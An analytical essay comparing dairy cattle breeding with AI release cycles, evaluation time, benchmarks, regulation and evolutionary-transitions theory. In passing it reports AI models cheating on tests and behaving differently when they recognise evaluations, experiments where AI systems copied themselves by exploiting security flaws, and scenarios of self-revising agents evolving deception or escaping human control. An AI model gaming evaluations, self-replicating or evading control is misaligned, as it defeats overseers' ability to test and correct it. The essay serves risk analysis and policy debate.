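### Faster generations of dairy cattle

US dairy breeders switched to choosing animals by DNA tests, a method called genomic selection. The first official evaluations came out in January 2009. García-Ruiz, Cole and colleagues (2016), in *Changes in genetic selection differentials and generation intervals*, found that after the switch, the average age at which bulls fathered the next breeding bulls fell from about seven years to less than two and a half. Yearly genetic gains in milk, fat and protein rose by 50% to 100%. Gains in fertility, lifespan and udder health, which depend less on genes and had been hard to select for, rose three- to fourfold.

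*Impact of Genomic Selection on Genetic Gain of Net Merit* (Ruiz-López, García-Ruiz and colleagues, 2018) gives figures for four kinds of Holstein parent. "Superiority" is how far the chosen parents' estimated lifetime profit exceeded their group's average.

| Parents | Interval, 2006–2010 | Interval, 2011–2016 | Superiority, 2006–2010 | Superiority, 2011–2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fathers of bulls | 6.6 years | 3.1 years | $370 | $521 |
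| Fathers of cows | 6.7 years | 5.3 years | $256 | $387 |
| Mothers of bulls | 4.0 years | 3.0 years | $192 | $350 |
| Mothers of cows | 3.7 years | 3.5 years | $27 | $32 |
| Total | 21.0 years | 14.9 years | $845 | $1,290 |

Yearly gain is the total superiority divided by the total interval, so it rose from about $40 to $87. Shorter intervals alone would have raised it to $57, and better parents alone to $61. Wiggans and Carrillo (2022), in *Genomic selection in United States dairy cattle*, attribute the doubling mainly to shorter intervals, but by these figures better parents contributed at least as much. Not all of the contribution from better parents was due to DNA tests, because superiority was already rising before 2009.

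French breeders gained less from shorter generations. Doublet, Croiseau and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of genomic selection on genetic diversity and genetic gain*, found that the generation interval of Holstein bulls halved but yearly genetic gain rose by only 33%. The gain per generation therefore fell by about a third.

Selecting efficiently for one trait can damage another. US Holsteins gave 79% more milk in 2004 than in 1964, but took about 30 days longer to conceive. *Genome changes due to artificial selection in U.S. Holstein cattle* describes a herd that researchers kept in the same conditions as selected cows but never selected for milk. Neither its milk yield nor its fertility changed, so selection caused the decline in the selected cows' fertility. Efficient selection can also increase inbreeding. *Inbreeding and runs of homozygosity before and after genomic selection* reports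 that the share of the genome where North American Holsteins had inherited matching DNA from both parents rose from 12% in 2011 to 15% in 2016.

AI companies face a similar trade-off. Suppose a company cuts its release interval from 140 days to 70, which leaves less time to test each candidate. Its accuracy in judging coding ability falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and in judging honesty from 0.6 to 0.2. Other things being equal, selection would improve coding ability 78% more per year, but honesty a third less. The equation covers only the gains from choosing among candidates, though, and engineers can also work on honesty directly.

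### How long evaluators get

*Limits to selection in U.S. dairy cattle* (Cole and Null) reports that US Holsteins have gone through about seven generations since 2009. OpenAI's GPT line took up to seven steps in 15 months, so the people who evaluate AI have had much less time than cattle breeders to learn how well their tests work.

Outside evaluators usually get at most a few weeks with a model. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) puts the longest continuous access to an OpenAI model before release at two to three weeks. By July 2026, some testers were getting only days, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). They often had to share one connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limit. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models recommends at least 20 business days for most tests.

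Three weeks is less than a third of the average release interval, so evaluators can finish some tests before a model comes out. Developing a new test may take much longer. For example, miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 only 70 days after Opus 4.6.

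More time for testing wouldn't solve every problem. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at the testing organisation METR, told Axios that models increasingly cheat on tests and learn to recognise them. A good result may show only how a model behaves when it recognises a test.

Evaluators could start earlier. In September 2026, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess models during training (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). OpenAI named no partner and set no terms of access, so it isn't clear how much more time evaluators will have.

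### How long a benchmark lasts

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely difficult maths problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved three of its 48 problems, or 6.25%, according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro later scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, from March 2026. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%.

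The benchmark had therefore lasted about 14 months, during which OpenAI released seven flagship models. The scores are not perfectly comparable because Epoch AI has revised the problem set. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI found issues with two problems in January 2026.

A benchmark's useful life is also shorter than these dates imply. It can't rank models that all fail or all pass, and a small benchmark gives noisy results in between. If a model scores 38% on 48 problems, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so one run can't reliably distinguish it from a model whose true score is 45%.

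Epoch AI had a harder test ready before the old one became too easy. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) came out two days before GPT-6 Astra and describes 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that nobody had solved by August 2026. Astra solved two, or 3%, and four other models solved none. This leaves plenty of room for improvement, but for now the test can't rank the other four.

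It is also expensive. A single run of Astra on the benchmark cost roughly $20,000. Epoch AI then made many more attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which brought the number of solved problems to five and the total cost to more than $220,000.

The set-up can greatly affect results on other tests too. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar environments when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests. On ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100%, but noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. An evaluator with time for only one version of a test could badly misjudge what the model can do.

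### How quickly users and firms switch

Users can respond quickly. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, many users complained, and the company brought GPT-4o back for paying customers within days. On OpenRouter, Llama lost its entire share of open-model use in about seven months, or three generations.

People who adapt models switch more slowly. Llama still had 11% of new derivatives 18 months after its peak, which is almost eight generations.

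Organisations that have to approve software before using it can be slower still. If a hospital takes nine months to test and approve a model, it starts using the model about four generations after release. By then the developer may be preparing to retire it, and any faults the hospital finds come too late to influence the models built in the meantime.

A firm can avoid this lag by automatically accepting every new version. But then it isn't selecting anything, and its use of a new model gives the developer no information about whether that model is better.

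### How quickly governments act

The EU adopted its AI Act on 13 June 2024, just over three years after the European Commission proposed it. The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In June 2026, the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes that postponed them. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives the new deadlines as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and August 2028 for others. The 16-month delay for standalone systems is by itself about as long as seven flagship generations.

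Other parts of the EU AI Act took effect on schedule on 2 August 2026. Companies now have to tell people when they are dealing with AI. The EU's AI Office also gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models that day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards the Act's demands on high-risk systems as excessive and argues that the Omnibus only gave the EU more time. But legislators also used the Omnibus to respond to newer harms by expanding the restrictions on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate deepfakes, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*.

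The US government has moved faster by relying on voluntary commitments. Companies signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Six of them later agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may hire auditors before the standards exist.

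Governments can act within a single generation when they deal with one model at a time. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners because the US government wanted time to assess its capabilities.

| Response | Time | Generations of 70 days |
|---|---|---|
| Longest outside testing of an OpenAI model before release | Up to 3 weeks | 0.3 |
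| Testing period in the EU code of practice | 4 weeks | 0.4 |
| US accord to the deadline for auditors | 93 days | 1.3 |
| Llama's loss of its share on OpenRouter | About 7 months | 3 |
| EU AI Act to enforcement for general-purpose models | 780 days | 11 |
| EU AI Act to duties for standalone high-risk systems | 1,267 days | 18 |

If the whole step from GPT-5 to GPT-6 counts as one generation, the longest lag in the table is only about three.

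### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the gap between fast technology and slow law the pacing problem. Measured in model generations, the gap can widen even if governments don't slow down. If a law always takes three years and the time between model releases falls from a year to four months, the lag rises from three generations to nine.

*The Social Control of Technology* (1980), by David Collingridge, describes a dilemma that faster lawmaking wouldn't remove. A technology is easy to change when it is new, but people don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies and policies that are easy to correct.

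Short generations ease part of this dilemma for AI. Developers replace their models within months anyway, so each release gives them a chance to change course. But the software, businesses and habits that people build around AI can outlast any one model, and these are much harder to replace.

Many rules also don't need revising for each model. The EU's duty to disclose AI applies to both GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Rules that contain technical thresholds go out of date sooner. Under the AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and dozens of models had passed that threshold by mid-2025. The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law, which shortens the lag.

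Automated testing could save time, as it did for cattle. The US dairy programme evaluates animals with newly submitted DNA every week. Wiggans and Carrillo explain that predictions from DNA get worse over the generations, because chromosomes reshuffle and separate the tested pieces of DNA from the genes that matter. Breeders therefore still need new records of milk, health and fertility, and the programme pays for some of them. Automated AI tests would probably need a similar supply of reports on how models behave in real use, to check that good scores still predict good behaviour.

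Developers can also correct a fault in the next release, or sooner, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. This works well for faults that users notice and that do little lasting damage, but badly for dangerous abilities in open-weight models, which developers can't recall.

Companies can slow down instead. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described new safeguards for pacing development. OpenAI was responding to a security incident involving Hugging Face and to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra came out 16 days later. That was 56 days after GPT-5.6, a shorter gap than the line's average, so the release dates don't show a delay, though OpenAI may have held the model back.

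annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes a legal minimum. After registering a new model with an auditor, a company would have to wait a fixed number of days before using it internally for anything except safety testing. The wait would start at ten days and might rise to 90. Companies could keep training in the meantime, so even a 90-day wait wouldn't necessarily reduce the number of releases. Evaluation could become more accurate without a matching increase in the generation interval. Progress would slow more if companies relied on their newest models to help build the next ones.

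### Thresholds for evolvable AI

All these lags are based on the assumption that an AI generation takes weeks or months. An agent that revised its own instructions every ten minutes would go through about 3,000 revisions in a three-week testing period. Tests of the original version might then be a poor guide to how the agent would behave a month after release.

Rana and Singh therefore want developers to assess whether the whole system could evolve, as well as what the model can do. They cite Continual Harness, a 2026 project in which an agent improves its own prompt, skills and memory as it runs. Their "evolvability risk assessment" would cover five properties:

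- whether the system can start new copies by itself
- whether prompts, memories, tools or code persist in later versions
- whether it can produce variation, for example by rewriting or fine-tuning itself
- whether rewards, benchmarks, user engagement or market success favour some versions over others
- whether it can act on the outside world, for example through browsers, cloud services or robots

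They would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of prompts, memories, tools and merged models. A release would have to meet fixed conditions. For example, the agent could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, its developers would have to be able to revoke every variant, and it would have to pass shutdown tests the developers had specified in advance.

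Such conditions could apply to every new model without revision, and the records would remove much of the guesswork from AI family trees. But Rana and Singh don't say how much of each property is too much. Many ordinary agents already keep memories, come in several versions and compete for users, so most of them might count as partly evolvable under a simple checklist.

Regulators could measure how many successors an average agent starts without human approval. If the number is above one, a population of agents can grow without people restarting it, and if it is below one, the population will die out unless they do.

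## Transitions theory with few lineages and few generations

A population of agents that start their own successors could evolve, but its members would still be separate agents. In a transition, selection acts on whole collectives, such as teams of agents or of agents and people, and must outweigh selection among their members. Whether it can do so depends on how much the members of a collective differ, how many collectives there are and how often the collectives reproduce.

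### The Price equation at two levels

In 1970, the geneticist George Price published an equation that divides evolutionary change into parts, and he soon extended it to groups. If all the collectives are the same size,

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[Covₖ(w, z)] + E(wδ)

Here z is a member's value for some trait and w is the number of offspring it leaves. Z and W are the averages of z and w in each collective, w̄ is the average number of offspring in the whole population, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average trait over one generation.

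Cov(W, Z) is selection between collectives. E[Covₖ(w, z)] is selection among the members of each collective, averaged over the collectives. In E(wδ), δ is how far offspring differ from their parent, whether through mutation or an engineer's changes. A covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise together, negative if one tends to fall as the other rises, and zero if either doesn't vary.

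Suppose one group of ten has eight helpers and two selfish members, and another has two helpers and eight selfish members. Each selfish member leaves one offspring plus twice the share of helpers in its group, and each helper leaves 0.5 fewer. Selfish members therefore leave more offspring than helpers within each group, but the group with more helpers leaves 22 offspring in total and the other only 13. Selection between groups contributes 0.135 and selection within them −0.08. If offspring are the same type as their parents, the total is 0.055. Dividing by w̄, the mean number of offspring per member (1.75), gives 0.031, so helpers rise from 50% to 53% of the population.

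If one group instead contains only helpers and the other only selfish members, selection within groups is zero and selection between them is 0.375. Helpers then rise from 50% to 71% in one generation.

Rainey's *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* describes an experiment that set the two levels of selection against each other. It used two strains of *Pseudomonas* that differed only in whether they glowed red or green, so an equal mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours, the researchers picked 30 of 60 small wells and started two new wells from each. When they picked at random, the green strain, which grew faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they picked the wells closest to an equal mixture, the wells stayed yellow.

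Selection between wells overcame selection within them, but this required 60 wells and destroying half of them every two days. Frontier AI has about a dozen developers, and 35 rounds of 70 days would take almost seven years.

### Identical copies and the one-cell bottleneck

Copies of one model have the same value z for any trait that depends only on the weights, so there is no selection on such traits within a group of copies. The group therefore doesn't need to evolve policing.

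Most animals achieve similar uniformity by starting life as a single cell. *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* lists this bottleneck among the ways bodies limit conflict between their cells, along with setting aside the reproductive cells early. Social amoebae don't grow from one cell and have evolved other defences against cheats. Even a body that starts as one cell accumulates mutations as it grows, and some of them cause cancer. Copying a file of weights introduces practically no errors, so a million copies of a model are more uniform than a million cells of one animal.

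Copies with identical weights may not work together. One copy might negotiate for a buyer and another for the seller. Their aims conflict, but neither gains descendants by winning, so the conflict isn't evolutionary. It could become evolutionary if agents passed their saved instructions or memories on to new agents, because these vary between copies.

The advantage of having no conflict also applies only to copies of the same model, not to a team of models from different companies or a partnership between people and AI. If a model has a harmful tendency, uniformity could make matters worse for people, since no copy would have evolved to resist the others.

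### Few collectives to select from

Drift can overwhelm selection among a few collectives, just as it can among a few models. Suppose five of ten collectives have a trait that gives them 5% more offspring. After one generation, the trait's expected share rises from 50% to 51.2%. If the collectives reproduce like a Wright–Fisher population of ten, chance typically moves that share by about 16 percentage points in either direction. By Kimura's formula, the trait has a 62% chance of eventually taking over and a 38% chance of disappearing.

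One-for-one replacement makes W the same for every company, so Cov(W, Z) is zero. If ten companies replace their models this way and the average score on a coding test rises from 60 to 70, all ten points fall under the equation's E(wδ) term, the change between parent and offspring. Some of those points would count as selection within companies if the population included unreleased candidates, but none would count as selection between companies.

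AI systems can therefore improve quickly without selection between collectives. However, transitions theory predicts that a collective will gain traits that help it reproduce as a whole. Engineers who improve a coding score are not trying to produce such traits, so the traits would have to arise as side effects of their work or through slow and unreliable selection between a few collectives.

### A population of one

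Biologists have argued for decades about Gaia, a case with even fewer members. In the 1970s, the chemist James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis gave that name to a system they proposed, in which living things keep the Earth's climate and chemistry suitable for life, somewhat as a body regulates itself. In *The Extended Phenotype* (1982), Richard Dawkins objected that natural selection couldn't have produced such a system. As *Making Evolutionary Sense of Gaia* explains, selection would need a population of biospheres that reproduced and competed for space in the universe.

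In *Darwinizing Gaia*, the biologist W. Ford Doolittle accepts that Gaia doesn't reproduce. He suggests extending Lewontin's principles so that differences in persistence count as well as differences in reproduction. Suppose 500 planets have stable biospheres with a 1% chance of dying out every million years, and another 500 have less stable ones with a 2% chance. After 100 million years, about 183 of the stable biospheres and 66 of the others would remain. Stable biospheres would have risen from 50% to 73% of the total, although none had reproduced. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations to show that selection of this general kind can work.

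Persistence can sort biospheres that already differ, but better ones arise only if the survivors keep changing and retain the changes that help them last. Dawkins argued that complex adaptations need a long series of reproductive steps, each improving slightly on the last. Doolittle's reply also requires many biospheres at the start, since a single one either survives or doesn't.

Frontier AI is in a slightly better position than Gaia because it has several lineages, and trained models have offspring in at least some senses. But persistence is still a poor filter when there are so few lineages. Suppose five of ten AI lineages each have a 10% chance of ending each year, and the other five each have a 20% chance. There is a 29% chance that, after five years, the second group will have at least as many surviving lineages as the first.

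The Gaia objection applies in full if the proposed collective is humanity and all its AI as one global system. If the collective is instead one person and an AI assistant, there are many millions of such pairs, but their assistants come from very few models. Most of the inherited differences between pairs would then come from the people and from whatever the assistants had saved about them.

Meynell and Lopez, in *Gaia*, suggest that the Earth is an organism but not a Darwinian individual. A global system of people and AI could similarly be tightly integrated and very important without having gone through an evolutionary transition.

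### Surroundings that make groups reproduce

Groups can't evolve the ability to reproduce through selection between groups, because that selection only works if groups already reproduce. One way around this problem is for the environment to reproduce the groups, which biologists call ecological scaffolding.

*Individuality Through Ecology* describes a model by Black, Bourrat and Rainey (2020) in which food comes in separate patches. Cells grow in a patch until the food runs out, then die. Occasionally, something like wind or water carries some of the living cells to new patches. Patches with more living cells at that moment seed more new patches, and each new patch resembles the one its founder came from. The patches therefore vary, reproduce and pass on their traits, although each is only a place containing food and cells.

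The outcome depends on when the cells disperse. If they disperse late, the fast growers have already used up their food and are dying, so patches of slow growers start more new patches. Slow growers still lose to fast growers whenever they share a patch, but each patch starts from a single cell, which limits how often that happens.

In another version of the model, reproducing cells could also produce helpers, which used food and never reproduced but made it easier for other cells to disperse. With late dispersal, the reproducing cells evolved to make a helper in about 15% of their divisions. This division of labour took much longer to settle than growth rates did, and some simulations ran for 2,000 generations of patches. At 70 days per generation, 2,000 generations would take 383 years.

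AI agents have a division of labour without any of this. One model can act as planner, programmer and tester if people give its copies different instructions, much as nerve and liver cells differ although they share a genome. New models also come from the training process rather than from running copies, much as an animal's offspring come from eggs and sperm rather than from the other cells in its body. In biology this arrangement had to evolve, because cells once reproduced for themselves, whereas running copies of AI models never did.

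A company could provide a scaffold for groups of agents by copying its most successful teams to new customers and shutting down the rest. The teams wouldn't have to evolve a way to reproduce, which could save many generations. The *Pseudomonas* mats, whose reproduction the researchers arranged, improved within ten generations. But the company would still need several teams that differed from one another, and it would have to choose which ones to copy based on their results.

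The groups may also fall apart when the scaffold is removed. In *Stability of ecologically scaffolded traits during evolutionary transitions in individuality*, Doulcier, Takacs and colleagues (2024) modelled cells that either divide or leave for another patch. When each cell inherited a fixed tendency to leave, that tendency changed with the conditions and returned to its old value when the original conditions returned. When cells could respond to how crowded their patch was, the new behaviour could persist after the conditions changed back.

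Doulcier and colleagues found that a new behaviour outlasts the scaffold that produced it only if three requirements are met. Both the old and the new behaviour must be stable under the original conditions, the scaffold must make the old one unstable, and the scaffold must last long enough for the population to evolve most of the way to the new one. Frontier AI would have particular trouble with the third requirement, because a company policy that lasted two years would cover only about ten releases.

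### Ratchets

Groups can also become permanent because their members can no longer live alone. In *Ratcheting the evolution of multicellularity* (2014), Libby and Ratcliff proposed that cells in early groups acquired traits that tied them to group life. They compared this to a ratchet, which turns easily in only one direction. According to the Santa Fe Institute, they warned that without such a mechanism, selection among cells could easily overwhelm the slower selection among groups.

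Cells that live in groups can benefit from returning to solitary life when conditions change. Snowflake yeast has about 10% lower fitness than single cells without selection for fast settling, and *Pseudomonas* mat-formers have a 20% disadvantage when they don't need to live at the surface. *Stabilizing multicellularity through ratcheting* simulated populations that repeatedly grew to 100,000 cells and then shrank to 100. Some mutations helped cells in groups but harmed any descendants that returned to living alone, while others made that return less likely.

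Suppose group-living cells are at a 10% disadvantage when conditions favour living alone. In the model, the average mutation that harms solitary cells raises the fitness of group-living cells in those conditions by 0.6 percentage points and lowers that of their solitary descendants by 2.9 points, so three such mutations would close the gap. When the gap was 50%, however, the simulated populations were too small or had too little time for the ratchet to make a noticeable difference.

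The ratchet model tracks cells that live in groups and cells that don't, but not the separate groups. Ratchets can therefore work with few groups, as long as there are plenty of members that vary. Copies of an AI model don't vary enough for this, but the people and organisations that use them do.

For example, an accounting firm might reorganise its work around AI. Each change makes the firm perform better with AI and worse without it. If the firm then lets its experienced staff go and discards its old procedures, it may have no practical way to return to working without AI. This could happen within a few years and without any firm reproducing.

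Unlike cells, managers can foresee this and keep a fallback. Some organisms also benefit from being able to reverse a transition. Slime moulds spend part of their lives as single cells and part in groups, so a ratchet in either direction would harm them. A firm that can't do without AI may still switch suppliers easily, as many OpenRouter customers have done. Its dependence on AI doesn't tie it to a particular lineage, whereas a human cell can't replace its mitochondria with those of another lineage.

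### Rainey's three routes

Rainey's 2026 article, *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, is about transitions in which a lineage itself produces one of the new individual's parts, as people have produced AI. Such a part can escape its maker's control, as some cancers in dogs and Tasmanian devils did when they became independent lineages that spread from animal to animal. Rainey considers three ways in which people and AI might combine. The generation times in the table depend on what reproduces in each case.

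| Route | What reproduces | Generation time | Could it form a new individual? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI coordinates human affairs but doesn't replicate | People | 20 to 30 years | No |
| AI lineages replicate and form partnerships with people | People and AI, at first separately | 20 to 30 years for people, possibly minutes for AI | Yes |
| Children receive AI systems derived from their parents' | Pairs of people and AI | 20 to 30 years | Yes |

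Rainey thinks current large language models broadly fit the non-replicating case. They could still influence human evolution by changing who does well and who has children. He imagines an extreme version in which institutions let people reproduce only in conjunction with particular AI systems. Even then, only people would evolve by natural selection, because the person and the AI would not reproduce as a unit.

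Having few AI lineages matters little in this case because the evolving population is humanity. Humanity has billions of members, but its generations are so long that any genetic response would be extremely slow.

If AI lineages replicated independently, they would have interests of their own, and their partnership with humans would need ways to prevent cheating. Even if an AI's copies had identical weights, the AI could still be in conflict with its human partners. Passing a family's AI to its children would tie the partners together more closely. But the *Pseudomonas* mats improved over ten generations, and ten human generations would take 200 to 300 years.

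Businesses could go through generations faster. Rainey points out that they vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If a business stored its routines, training methods and knowledge in an AI system, it could copy that system to a new site and recruit new people to work with it. A business that founded a new branch every year could go through ten generations in ten years. There are also far more businesses than frontier developers, so selection between businesses would be less noisy. If they all used the same few models, the inherited differences between them would mostly be in their routines.

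Rainey warns that people wouldn't necessarily stay in control of such a combination. Once selection acts on the whole, a part doesn't keep control because it came first. The bacterium that became the mitochondrion lost most of its genes and now depends on the cell's nucleus.

### The exchange in PNAS

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned in PNAS in April 2026 that AI development could move from their breeder scenario to their ecosystem scenario. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they think human control of reproduction must be complete, because partial control would favour whatever escaped it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

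That argument depends on both numbers and variation. If a security program removes 99% of a million rogue copies, 10,000 are left. With only ten copies, it has a 90% chance of removing them all. If the copies are identical, the survivors survived by chance and won't be any harder to remove next time. The comparison with antibiotics is therefore strong for large numbers of self-modifying agents but weak for a few copies of a fixed model.

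Maarten Boudry answered in a PNAS commentary. In a longer version, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he argues that greater intelligence doesn't bring a desire for self-preservation or dominance, which programmers would have to put in or blind selection would have to produce over thousands of generations. His example is chess computers, which are now far better than any human player but no harder to control. This is fairly weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves.

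The two sides also disagree about what counts as breeding. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem. This system keeps an archive of coding agents and uses a language model to write new versions of them. Boudry replies that people chose the coding tests that largely decide which agents have offspring. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also argue that open-weight models have so many users with different aims that the result looks more like ecology than farming. Boudry compares this to dogs and medieval crops, which thousands of breeders changed in different directions without a central plan.

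Boudry is right that having many selectors doesn't make selection blind. But it does make a bad line harder to stop, which matters more. A dog breeder can usually stop a dangerous dog from having puppies, but once a model's weights are public, nobody can recall them.

Boudry's claim about generations depends more on the unit than his other claims do. His later essay *What Does AI Want?* refers to millions of rounds of selection instead of thousands.

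| Time per generation | 1,000 generations | 1 million generations |
|---|---|---|
| 70 days (flagship release) | 192 years | 192,000 years |
| 10 minutes (self-revising agent, assumed) | 7 days | 19 years |

Even the lower figure is reassuring about flagship models, but it gives very little reassurance about agents that rewrite themselves every few minutes, provided their revisions persist and compete.

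Neither figure comes from a measured case. A dangerous behaviour also may not have to evolve from nothing. Boudry explains that language models can produce deceptive text because they learned from people who deceive, so selection might only have to make an existing behaviour more common. If a behaviour doubled the number of successors an agent left, it could rise from 1% of a population to 99% in about 13 generations. That would take roughly two hours for the self-revising agents and two and a half years at the pace of flagship releases. At present, Boudry expects deception to reduce the number of successors, because companies retrain models that behave deceptively.

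In their published reply, Müller and colleagues rely mostly on arguments that don't depend on there being many generations. They say breeding can fail too, because people can judge a complex AI system only by how it behaves, and tests may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of finding no failures, but a million copies each doing one task a day would fail ten times a day.

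Boudry responds that breeders always chose animals by appearance and behaviour, without understanding their genes. That is true, but unlike a misjudged dog, a misjudged AI model can have a million identical copies within a week.

Müller and colleagues also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves, in some cases by exploiting security flaws in other computers. They acknowledge that this ability didn't evolve. But a system that can already copy itself doesn't need thousands of generations to acquire the means to leave human control. It would still need heritable variation to evolve afterwards.

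Finally, they appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty shouldn't delay action against serious or irreversible harm. Boudry objects that the principle leaves out the benefits lost by giving up a technology. He blames it for opposition to nuclear power, which led to more deaths from fossil fuel pollution. But he accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. Counting generations shows that the case for caution doesn't depend on AI having already evolved selfish drives, but it can't settle how cautious to be.

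Boudry also doubts that AI evolving in the wild would end civilisation, because defenders have kept up with computer viruses for decades and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. But his biological examples mostly come from species with a long shared history. A new disease can do much more damage to a host with no defences. Chestnut blight, for example, killed billions of American chestnut trees in the twentieth century.

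### What happens to the theory's predictions

The table below assumes that people continue to train and release frontier models, with about a dozen developers and 70 days between releases. Large populations of self-copying agents would make adaptation by selection much more likely. If the copies passed on their differences, conflict between them would also return.

| Prediction of transitions theory | Result for frontier AI | Reason |
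|---|---|---|
| Low conflict within the collective | Kept for copies of one model | The copies have no inherited differences in their weights. This doesn't extend to mixed teams of models or to people and AI. |
| Division of labour evolves after groups form | Reversed in order | Copies take on different jobs as soon as people instruct them, and they never reproduced for themselves. |
| Selection adapts the collective as a whole | Weakened | There are few collectives and few generations, and one-for-one replacement leaves no selection between companies. |
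| The transition becomes irreversible | Weakened | Companies can replace models or change how they combine them. People may still become unable to do without AI in general. |
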